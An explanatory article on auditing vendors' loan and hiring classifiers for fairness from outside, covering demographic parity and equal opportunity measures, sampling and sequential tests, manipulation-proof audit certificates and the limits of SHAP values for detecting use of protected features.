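# Black-Box Fairness Audits of Vendors' Classifiers

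## The auditor, the vendor and what passes between them

A fairness audit of a classifier is an assessment, usually by someone outside the organisation that built it, of whether the classifier treats groups of people differently and whether the difference is acceptable. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A lender might use one to sort loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse, and an employer might use one to screen job applications. Researchers and journalists have run such audits on their own initiative for years, and some laws now require them. Since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists further audit and assessment duties in European and Canadian law.

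A lender that wants to know whether its loan classifier is fair may have built the classifier or bought it. If the lender built it, the lender is also the vendor, the party that builds the classifier and controls its data and code. If the lender bought it, the lender may know little more about how it works than an outsider would. US regulators have considered this second case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on discrimination in lending, allows scoring systems that use the pooled data of several lenders, but its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) makes each lender responsible for validating the system on its own data once it has that data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, describes revised guidance on model risk that discusses how banks should validate vendors' products but sets no enforceable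 standards.

The auditor is an outside party who assesses the classifier but cannot change it or the steps that prepare its data. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by the organisation from those who are not, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A hired auditor's contract sets the scope of the work, while an uninvited auditor may have access only to the public interface. Often the auditor can only send the classifier inputs, read its outputs, and look at data the vendor has already prepared. How much the auditor can conclude about fairness from this access depends largely on what the vendor did to the data.

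### From application to decision

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example of a lender with four applicants. Ann is 30 and has a bachelor's degree. Bob is 40 with the same degree, Cat is 50 and finished high school, and Dan is 40 with a master's. According to the lender's data, Ann, Bob and Cat are good risks and Dan is not. The classifier approves everyone except Ann.

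The example has only two features, age and education, but a real application would go through much more processing. Ann might fill in a form with her date of birth, degree, income, employer, postcode and years in her current job, leaving the last field blank (these extra details are made up). The vendor first selects the data, deciding which past applicants the model will learn from and which fields to keep, and perhaps dropping the postcode. It then cleans the data, either filling in the blank with a typical value or throwing out the record. If it throws out records like Ann's, nobody who works from the prepared data will know that these people applied.

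Next, analysts group values. They often replace exact numbers with ranges (bucketing), so Ann's 30 might become "under 50". They also merge categories. The US census survey data in Hwang and colleagues' experiments have eight race categories, and analysts often combine the smallest into "other". Encoding then turns words into numbers that the model can process. A common method gives each category its own column, so Ann gets a 1 under "bachelor's" and a 0 under "high school" and "master's".

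All of this is data engineering, and it produces the pre-processed data. The model then turns Ann's row of numbers into a score between 0 and 1, say 0.48. The lender compares the score with a threshold, say 0.50, and refuses her because her score is below it.

An auditor who works from prepared data and queries sees Ann's encoded row and the refusal. The vendor keeps the form, the discarded records and the reason for drawing a line at 50. The vendor may also keep the score and the threshold, if the interface returns only a yes or a no. The auditor then can't distinguish a near miss at 0.48 from a score of 0.05.

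The result also depends on where a query enters the sequence. If the auditor types an application into the lender's own online form, the query runs through all of the data engineering, and the answer reflects those steps even though the auditor cannot see them. If the auditor instead sends an encoded row straight to the model, the test skips everything the vendor did to get from the form to the row. That tests only the model, and the lender's treatment of applicants could still be better or worse than the model's. Cen and Alur observe that the New York rules do not specify whether a bias audit covers the tool alone, the entire decision process around it, or some part of that process.

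### What the auditor holds

In the audit scenario in Hwang and colleagues, the vendor has full access to the data, the classifier and the pipelines for data engineering and modelling, and can change any of them. The auditor receives a fixed copy of the pre-processed data and can query the model without seeing inside it, but cannot do any data engineering. The auditor can also run SHAP, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a given prediction. Running SHAP on the records in the copy shows how often the model appears to rely on a protected feature, an attribute such as race, sex or age whose use in decisions the law restricts.

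Hwang and colleagues assume a hostile vendor that wants to use protected features without appearing to. They find that ordinary-looking choices in data preparation can make such a feature seem less important than it is. An honest vendor can leave the auditor with much the same problem. For example, if the copy gives age only as "under 50" or "50 and above" because someone years ago found the table easier to read that way, the auditor cannot compare 30-year-olds with 45-year-olds.

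In the four-person example, the coarse copy holds one clue. Ann and Bob now have identical rows, under 50 with a bachelor's degree, but the lender refused one and approved the other. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same input could not have made both decisions from these rows, so either it works from finer data or a person overrode it. The clue is easy to notice with two features, but it mostly disappears with a few dozen because identical rows are rare.

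Auditors who bring their own inputs are better placed because they do not depend on the vendor's choice of records. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the auditor collects a set of inputs, queries the classifier on them and computes a fairness figure from the answers. The set can include the kinds of people whom the vendor removed when cleaning its data, or the same application twice with one detail changed. But the auditor has to find realistic applications, know which group each applicant belongs to, and put everything into a form that the interface accepts. If the interface accepts only encoded rows, the auditor needs the vendor's encoding rules and so again depends partly on the vendor.

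Some auditors get scores as well as decisions. Others get documents on how the vendor trained the model, such as what it optimised and which quality checks it ran. An auditor with the raw data can check what selection and cleaning removed, but still needs to query the model. Cen and Alur, who want query access as the minimum for any audit, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in fairness as well as accuracy.

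White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's internals. Cen and Alur describe it as covering the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. An auditor with the code could read the line that turns 30 into "under 50" and still not have Ann's form.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare query access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. The comparison suits an auditor who chooses the inputs. In Hwang and colleagues' scenario, the vendor supplies them, which is like crash-testing the car on a track that the manufacturer built.

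### Measuring a difference

Suppose the lender decides on 300 applications from two groups, with these made-up results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Approved | 120 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| Applicants who would repay | 150 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 108 | 42 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 72% | 70% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Godinot and colleagues write it as d = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the two rates. The classifier passes if the absolute value of d is no larger than a tolerance ε. Here the gap is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points, so this lender fails at a tolerance of 10 points and passes at 20. The formula does not determine which tolerance to use. Godinot and colleagues also distinguish the gap across the whole population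 of applicants, which the auditor typically cannot observe, from the gap on the audit set, the inputs on which the auditor queries the classifier. The audit-set gap is an estimate of the population gap.

The impact ratio is a group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. For group B it is 45/60, or 0.75. New York's rules require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratio and the gap can give quite different impressions of a lender. If the lender approved only 6% of group A and 4.5% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would shrink to 1.5 points.

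Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Those rates are 72% and 70% for the two groups, so the lender comes within 2 points of equal opportunity. Its demographic parity gap is 15 points, largely because 75% of group A would repay and only 60% of group B would. Which figure describes the lender's fairness depends on what one thinks a lender owes applicants, and an auditor who reports only one has taken a position on that question.

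The measures also need different data. The gap and the ratio require only decisions and group membership. Equal opportunity also requires knowing who would repay, which a lender learns only about the people it lends to. Hwang and colleagues can label Ann a good risk because she is an example. A real lender that had refused her would have to guess whether she would have repaid, perhaps from the behaviour of similar borrowers or from her record elsewhere, and the auditor would receive that guess as another column in the vendor's data. An equal opportunity figure therefore depends more on the vendor's data engineering than an approval rate does.

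### Outcomes, use and lawfulness

Audits often conflate whether outcomes differ by group, whether the model uses a protected feature, and whether the difference is justified or lawful. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The lender in the table could arrive at its 15-point gap without any column for race if a permitted feature, such as postcode, acted as a proxy by carrying information about race. A model might also rely heavily on age and still approve young and old applicants at equal rates, because another feature offsets the effect. Approval rates measure outcomes, while SHAP measures how much the model uses each feature. An auditor who has only one of these measurements should not report on what the other measures.

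Using a protected feature also does not always break the law. The vendor in Hwang and colleagues fears a lawsuit over Ann's age. Under the CFPB's official interpretations, a credit scoring system that meets set standards of statistical soundness may use age as a predictive factor, provided that an elderly applicant's age does not count against them. Ann is 30, so if SHAP ranked her age as the top reason for her refusal, the auditor would have evidence that the model used age but quite possibly no violation, at least under the federal lending rules. The same result for race would be far more serious, since the interpretations allow age but no other protected characteristic as a variable.

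US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is discrimination based on a protected characteristic itself, from disparate impact, which is the disproportionate effect of a policy that is neutral on its face. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes disparate-impact liability as covering policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute on lending discrimination. In April 2026, the CFPB amended its regulation to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for them. The amended interpretations still prohibit neutral criteria that work as proxies, but only where someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage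 people based on protected characteristics.

The amendment took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. Lawsuits in the District of Columbia and Massachusetts are challenging it. While the amendment remains in effect, a 15-point gap in mortgage approvals could support a claim under the Fair Housing Act but, on the CFPB's reading, would not be enough for one under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

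Querying a classifier does not reveal the facts that decide such cases. The CFPB's test for proxies depends on intention, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions. Where disparate-impact claims remain available, the lender can reply that the criterion has a legitimate rationale, for instance that it predicts repayment. The evidence for or against that is in the lender's own repayment records.

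## What queries can show about outcomes for different groups

An auditor who sends applications to a lender's classifier and counts the approvals is taking a sample, so a different set of applications would have given somewhat different approval rates. Statistical methods can estimate the size of that variation, provided that the classifier processes the auditor's applications the same way it processes everyone else's. We assume for now that it does, since auditors have separate methods for checking this.

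### Sampling error

Suppose the auditor draws 200 applicants at random from each of two groups, and the classifier approves 50% of the first group and 42% of the second. The estimated gap is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from one audit set to the next, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Here it comes to about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 8 points plus or minus 10. The true gap could be as large as 18 points, or there could be no gap at all. If the tolerance is 5 points, this audit has settled nothing.

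The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many people. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points takes about 2,100 people per group, and plus or minus 1 point takes about 19,000. Even with 2,100 per group, an estimate of 8 points gives an interval from 5 to 11, which only just clears the 5-point tolerance.

The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 2,000 people from the first group and 50 from the second, the margin is about 14 points, and adding people to the first group would hardly reduce it. This is a serious problem for rules like New York's, which require figures on combinations of sex and race, because some combinations may contain very few people. Impact ratios are no more precise. In the example with 200 people per group, the ratio is 0.84, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 1.04.

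The formula for the confidence interval does not depend on the type of model, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether the classifier is a ten-rule scorecard or a large neural network. The formula requires little more than a random sample. However, an auditor who uses data prepared by the vendor may be sampling from the wrong population, and the confidence interval does not account for that error.

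An auditor can sometimes correct for an audit set that doesn't match the applicant population. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) weights each person by their share of the population divided by their chance of entering the audit set. If graduates are twice as common in the audit set as among applicants, each graduate counts half. The correction makes the audit longer, and it works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of entering. It can't correct for missing applicants if, for example, the vendor deleted everyone who left a field blank.

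### Stopping when the evidence is enough

The calculation above assumes that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. Because queries can be expensive, an auditor may prefer to send some first and send more only if the result is unclear. With ordinary statistical tests, this raises the chance of wrongly concluding that a fair classifier is unfair. An auditor who tests a fresh batch of applicants every week, with a 5% risk of this error each time, has a 40% chance of making it at least once within ten weeks.

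Chugg and colleagues solve this with a test they describe as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1. In each round, she chooses a stake, λ, before seeing the classifier's decisions on one applicant from each group. She then multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(y₁ − y₂), where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With a stake of 0.16, she gains 16% if the classifier approves only the applicant from the first group and loses 16% if it approves only the one from the second. If it approves both or refuses both, her wealth stays the same.

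Against a fair classifier these bets break even on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check her wealth after every round and declare the classifier unfair as soon as her wealth reaches $20, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. With approval rates of 50% and 42%, the best fixed stake is 0.16. Her wealth then grows by about 0.6% a round and reaches $20 after roughly 470 rounds. A real auditor does not know the best stake and has to learn it from earlier answers, so reaching $20 takes longer.

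Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a standard test on credit, census and insurance data. When they repeated the standard test without correcting for the repetition, its false alarm rate rose above 50% in some cases. Correcting for it lowered the rate, but the standard test then usually needed more data than the betting test.

If the true gap is Δ, the expected number of rounds needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/Δ². With a tolerance of ε it grows as 1/(Δ − ε)², so detecting an 8-point gap takes about seven times as many rounds with a tolerance of 5 points as with none. If the classifier is fair, the sceptic's wealth usually never reaches $20 and the auditor eventually runs out of queries, but running out of queries does not show that the classifier is fair.

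### What scores add to decisions

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a test that can find either a violation or compliance. After each answer, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of approval rates for the two groups with a gap above the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair with a gap within it. The auditor declares a violation if the first pair makes the data about 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance if the second makes the data nearly 5 times as likely as the first does. The audit is inconclusive if it reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries or before the data run out.

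They ran this test on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups and a tolerance of 5 points. One dataset was census survey data from California, and the other was Adult, a common fairness benchmark. The auditor saw either decisions, scores between 0 and 1, or logits. A logit is the raw number that the network converts into a score, and it can take any value. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one of the networks.

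| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751, mostly inconclusive | 2,757, mostly inconclusive | 2,512, mostly inconclusive |

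Audits for demographic parity took fewer queries when the auditor could see more of the output. The size of the gap mattered more, since even with decisions alone, the audit on Adult took less than a tenth as many queries as the one on the California data. The number of queries also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,345 around the average of 2,349. In a quarter of those runs, the auditor reached no verdict. A comparison that always used all 4,000 queries was right in every run.

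The query savings from using scores and logits need some caution, because these tests compare the groups' average scores or logits, not their approval rates. With a threshold of 0.50, a lender approves everyone in a group whose members all score 0.51, but only half of a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, although the two averages are almost the same. Logits also have their own units, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate tolerance for them. Some of the drop from 2,349 queries to 708 may therefore come from asking an easier question. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also took their stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test, and they do not claim that these thresholds guarantee a particular error rate.

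### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Equal opportunity audits did worse in these experiments, even though the researchers knew everyone's true outcome. These audits can use only people with a positive outcome (here, an income above $50,000), so they have a smaller pool to draw from. On the Adult dataset, the true gap exceeded the tolerance by 2.5 points, yet an auditor who saw only decisions reached no verdict in 80% of runs.

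Lenders have much less evidence, because they have no repayment records for the people they refused. In the earlier made-up example, the lender approved 45 people in group B, of whom 42 repaid, and refused 55. If none of those 55 would have repaid, the lender approved 100% of the people in group B who would repay. If all 55 would have repaid, it approved 42 out of 97, or 43%. For group A, with 108 repaid loans and 80 refusals, the range is 57% to 100%. The lender's records are therefore consistent with an equal opportunity gap of anywhere from 57 points in favour of group A to 43 points in favour of group B. The true gap was 2 points in favour of group A, but no number of queries to the classifier would reveal it, because the classifier's outputs don't show which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

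The auditor can't infer the equal opportunity gap from approval rates either. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also trained a network on Adult to equalise the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Its demographic parity gap was 0.4 points, but its equal opportunity gap was 32 points.

The remaining option is to lend to some of the people whom the classifier refused and see whether they repay. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show how to do this cheaply in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*. In their model, the auditor pays a small fee to collect a refused applicant's details and much more if that person receives a loan and defaults. Their method takes one group at a time and lends only to refused applicants from that group. The obvious alternative is to lend to every refused applicant until every group has enough outcomes, but the auditor then pays for defaults that add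 nothing to the estimate. They prove that no method can do much better than theirs without assumptions about the data. On Adult and a dataset of law school students, their methods cost about half as much as the obvious one.

Most lenders still cannot come close to obtaining the formal guarantee. The published formula requires about 330,000 people for each combination of group and outcome to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a fair classifier from one that exceeds the tolerance by 10 points. The experiments used far fewer, and in some of them Das and colleagues capped the number at 1,000 to keep the running time manageable. With extra assumptions about how applicants' features are distributed, they can keep the number of deliberate defaults from growing as the auditor demands more precision. But every version of the method needs a lender willing to make loans to applicants its own classifier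 rejects, so an auditor who can only send queries cannot use any of them.

### Choosing whom to ask about

Unlike the demographic parity audits described so far, an active audit uses earlier answers to choose the next query. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies this idea to language models used as classifiers. The auditor trains stand-in models that reproduce the scores seen so far, then finds the stand-ins with the largest and smallest fairness gaps. These two gaps serve as upper and lower bounds on the true gap. The auditor then queries an input on which the two stand-ins disagree, because the answer will differ from at least one stand-in's prediction and should bring the bounds closer together. If no stand-in can imitate the vendor's model, however, the true gap may lie outside the bounds.

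Vendors may worry that an auditor who chooses queries well could copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that each contain one person from every group and return an answer that does not disclose the model's prediction for any individual. This makes the model harder to copy, but the auditor can still measure differences between groups.

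*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the theory of how much choosing queries well can reduce the number an auditor needs. The reduction depends on what the auditor knows about the model. Suppose the auditor knows it is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and approves anyone whose total passes a threshold. The auditor can then vary one feature at a time and use binary search to find the value at which the decision flips. After doing this for every feature, the auditor can calculate the approval rate without sampling anyone.

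The number of queries needed grows with the number of features but hardly at all with the precision. Yan and Zhang calculate that, for a model with 20 features, estimating one group's approval rate to within 3 percentage points takes at most about 500 queries, and getting within 1 point takes about 550. Random sampling takes about 1,070 and 9,600 queries for the same margins.

Few auditors could achieve this saving. They would have to know that the model is linear and know the distribution of each group's features, which the method assumes is normal. Some of the searches also start from extreme inputs. In the 1-point case, these inputs are more than 100,000 standard deviations from the average applicant, and no loan application form would accept them.

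For more flexible models, choosing queries strategically has little advantage over random sampling. Yan and Zhang prove that if a class of models is flexible enough, then for any strategy there is some model and some population on which the strategy needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap to within ε. Random sampling needs the same order of queries and no knowledge of the model.

### From an estimate to a certificate

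These results apply only to the classifier as it was on the day of the audit. Vendors retrain their models, and a regulator or customer would like to know whether last year's audit still applies. Yan and Zhang therefore define a stronger goal, which they call manipulation-proofness. The auditor must choose the audit set so that all models of the declared type that give the same answers on it have nearly the same fairness gap. The estimate would then also hold approximately for later models of that type, as long as their answers on the audit set stay the same.

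An accurate estimate of a group's approval rate may not hold for later versions of the model. Suppose a group has 2,000 members and the auditor queries a random 1,000 of them. The estimate will be within a few percentage points of the true rate. But if the model is flexible enough, a later version could give the same answers for those 1,000 people and very different answers for the rest, changing the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

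Yan and Zhang describe the best possible strategy for building a certificate, but prove that calculating it, even approximately, is computationally intractable, so they offer a practical algorithm instead. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, tested this algorithm on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, and found that it was never substantially better than choosing people at random. They also tested a version that tolerates a few changed answers, because ordinary retraining changes some answers even when the vendor is honest. This version saved up to 400 queries, about two thirds of the total, when the model was a decision tree, but none when it was linear.

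A later result explains why it is so hard to beat random choice. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider models that can fit any pattern of approvals and refusals whatsoever. With such a model, the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the answer for anyone else. The range of gaps that remain possible for a later model then has a width of

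2 − (share of group A in the audit set + share of group B in the audit set)

where 2 is the largest possible width, since the gap can run from −1 to 1. The formula counts how many people from each group are in the audit set. Who they are makes no difference, and a random draw can supply the same numbers, so no strategy can beat random sampling. An auditor who does not know what type of model the vendor uses is in the same position, because any pattern might then be possible.

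The theorem concerns certificates for later models and does not imply that flexible models cannot be audited. An auditor can still estimate today's gap to within 3 points with about 2,100 people per group, however flexible the model is.

### How far a later model can depart from the audited one

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, turn this into a bound on how much worse the gap can get. Suppose each group has 500 people, and the classifier approves 250 in group A and 200 in group B, so the gap is 0.1. A later model could widen it by approving people in group A whom the present model refuses, or by refusing people in group B whom it approves. Call the number of such people N. Here N is 250 + 200 = 450. If the auditor can query at most B people and the later model has to agree on all of them, then the gap can still rise by at least

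(N − B)/s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. With 150 queries the rise is (450 − 150)/500 = 0.6, which would take the gap from 0.1 to 0.7. If the groups are the same size, as here, this is exactly how far the gap can widen against the best possible audit set.

That audit set would be very odd. All 150 people in it would come from the 450, so the classifier would refuse everyone in the set from group A and approve everyone in it from group B. To choose the set, the auditor would also need to know the classifier's decisions before asking for them. A random sample of 150 would include only about 68 of the 450 and allow a rise of about 0.77.

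The specially chosen 150 people limit the gap more tightly in one direction but less tightly in the other, so they don't narrow the range overall compared with random sampling. With 75 people chosen at random from each group, a later model's gap could lie anywhere from about −0.84 to 0.87. With the specially chosen 150, it could lie anywhere from −1 to 0.7. Both ranges are 1.7 wide, as the 2024 theorem requires.

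Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants the audit set to accurately reflect the present model. If half of the 150 people come from each group, and the gap in the audit set must be within 5 points of the true one, their formula allows a rise of about 0.73. An audit set that is good for estimating the present model's gap therefore gives less protection against a later model than one designed only for protection.

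These are worst cases because the bound assumes a vendor with unlimited computing power that can switch to any classifier, as long as it matches the old one on the audited inputs. The bound also assumes a single audit with no later checks. It doesn't account for accuracy, although a lender that changed 300 decisions out of 1,000 just to widen a gap would probably lose a lot of money on bad loans.

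In tests with real types of model, the rise in the gap always stayed well below the bound. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased model of the same type as the audited one that still agreed with every audited answer. They used logistic regression, a standard linear method, on three datasets and a small neural network on one of them. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the rise was very small once the audit set had more than about 50 people. A linear model has a single straight boundary between approvals and refusals, and a few dozen known answers leave little room to shift it.

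Godinot and colleagues tested a wider range of models in the 2024 paper, using 500 combinations of model type and settings and an audit set containing 10% of the data. On their two larger datasets, linear models left almost no room for a later model to differ, while some tree-based models on the census data left nearly the full width of 2. The most accurate settings were mostly easy to audit, which helps the auditor if the vendor only wants an accurate model. But a vendor that wanted more freedom could usually get it by giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy. Results were less clear on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students, because even simple models can fit most of a dataset that small.

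The value of a certificate therefore depends on the type of model, and the auditor often has to trust the vendor about the type. Repeating the old queries will catch only changes that affect the old audit set. A new random sample can also catch changes outside that set, and it takes no more queries than the first sample did. The auditor can also keep the betting test running. When Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the test still detected the change while keeping its limit on false alarms. This works only if the vendor keeps answering queries after the first audit, which a contract for a one-off audit may not require.

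## What a SHAP value says about the use of a protected feature

Approval rates can differ between groups whether or not the classifier uses a protected feature. To find out which features a classifier relies on, auditors often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, with the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

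### Dividing a prediction among features

Suppose you learn an applicant's features one at a time, in random order, and after each one you recalculate the prediction you expect. Each new feature moves that expectation up or down. A feature's SHAP value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

In symbols, the SHAP value of feature j for one applicant is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

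where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the prediction you would expect if you knew only the features in S, so the second bracket is the move that j causes. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

In any order, the moves start at the average prediction, which is the baseline, and end at the applicant's prediction. The SHAP values therefore sum to the prediction minus the baseline. In a made-up example, Ann scores 0.48 and the baseline is 0.60, so her values must sum to −0.12. They might be −0.15 for age, +0.05 for education and −0.02 for income.

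The baseline is an average over the background data, the reference records SHAP uses to fill in features it treats as absent. An auditor who has only the vendor's prepared copy of the data usually has to take the background data from it, so how the vendor selected and cleaned the records can affect every SHAP value.

SHAP also needs many queries. With 20 features there are about half a million sets S for each feature, so the software samples them and tries each sampled set with many background records. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used 500 sets and 100 background records in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, or about 50,000 queries per applicant. The sequential audits of approval rates described earlier stopped at 4,000 queries in total.

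### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

A classifier cannot run on half an application, so SHAP has to supply something for the absent features. Interventional SHAP keeps the applicant's known features and draws the rest from the background data, whatever the known ones are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional SHAP draws the rest only from people who share the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

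Here f is the classifier, x is the applicant's record and X is a random record. If Ann's age, 30, is the only known feature, interventional SHAP may give her 35 years in her current job, while conditional SHAP gives her the job history of another 30-year-old. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two definitions of v agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in data about people.

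In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe interventional SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. They trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero value because it correlates with features the model does use.

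"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP depends on the purpose, and that a bank explaining a refusal should use the interventional version because an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores. In a test on loans from the lending site LendingClub, moving each applicant's top-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the features were ranked by interventional SHAP.

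Both versions have practical problems. Interventional SHAP queries the model on combinations of features unlike any in its training data, where its outputs may mean little. Conditional SHAP requires the auditor to estimate from the same prepared data how the features vary together, for every set of known features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They also cite work showing that a vendor could make a discriminatory model look fair under a common form of interventional SHAP. The SHAP software uses the interventional version by default, according to Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*.

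### A classifier that uses only postcode

Suppose a lender's classifier approves everyone with postcode P = 1 and refuses everyone with P = 0. The applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A = 1 and A = 0, and P matches A for 90% of each group. The classifier does not use A, but it approves 90% of the group with A = 1 and 10% of the group with A = 0, so the demographic parity gap is 0.8.

Take an approved applicant with A = 1 and P = 1. The table gives the expected prediction for each set of known features.

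| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P only | 1 | 1 |
| A and P | 1 | 1 |

With two features, SHAP averages over only two orders. Under interventional SHAP, learning A changes nothing whether it comes before or after P, so A gets 0 and P gets 0.5. A also gets 0 for every other applicant, although the gap between the groups is 80 percentage points.

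Under conditional SHAP, learning A first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, because most people with A = 1 live in the approved postcode. Learning A after P adds nothing. A's SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, and P's is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. In both versions of SHAP, the values for A and P sum to 0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the baseline of 0.5.

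If the auditor wants to know whether the classifier uses A, the interventional value of zero is the right answer, since changing A alone would not change anyone's decision. It is not evidence of equal outcomes, however. An accurately calculated non-zero interventional value shows that the classifier responds to a feature, though perhaps only on combinations of feature values that no real applicant has.

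Conditional SHAP is a poor guide to whether a model uses a feature because it mixes use with correlation. Suppose a second lender approves everyone with A = 1 and refuses everyone else. For the same applicant, the conditional values are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for P. A's conditional value differs by only 0.1 between the two lenders, even though the first decides by postcode and the second by the protected attribute. A's interventional value rises from 0 to 0.5.

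Conditional SHAP reflects the difference in outcomes between the first lender's groups, but understates it. A's SHAP value is 0.2 for everyone with A = 1, including those the lender refuses, and −0.2 for everyone with A = 0. These values differ by 0.4, while the gap in approval rates is 0.8. An auditor who wants to measure the gap should compare approval rates instead.

Conditional values also depend on which features the auditor includes. If the data include a sales-region code that always matches the postcode, the value of A for our applicant falls from 0.2 to about 0.13, even though no decision changes. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same function can produce different figures for this reason.

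The background data matter just as much. If they contain only people with A = 1, the baseline is 0.9 and the interventional value of P for our applicant is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes such values to report how they filled in absent features and what reference data they used. A reader of an audit cannot interpret a SHAP value of 0.1 without both facts.

Neither version shows whether the lender is justified in using postcode.

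### When zero does imply equal outcomes

Mougan and colleagues prove that, in one simple case, predictions do not depend on group if the protected feature's SHAP value is zero for everyone. The model must be linear, the protected feature must be one of its inputs, and all the features must be independent of one another. But independence means that no other feature carries information about the protected one, so the result does not apply when other features act as proxies, which are what an auditor would be looking for.

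Even if a feature's interventional and conditional SHAP values are both zero, that proves little when features depend on one another. In one counterexample, a score depends on a single number that is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. People with −1 or 1 form one group, and people with −2 or 2 form the other. The interventional value of group membership is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional value is also zero because the average score is the same in both groups, so learning someone's group does not change their expected score.

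The two groups' scores are still very different. If the score is the number itself and a lender approves everyone who scores above 1.5, the lender approves half of one group and nobody in the other. Conditional SHAP would detect this if the auditor ran it on the decisions instead of the scores. An auditor who receives both should therefore check which one the SHAP values were computed on.

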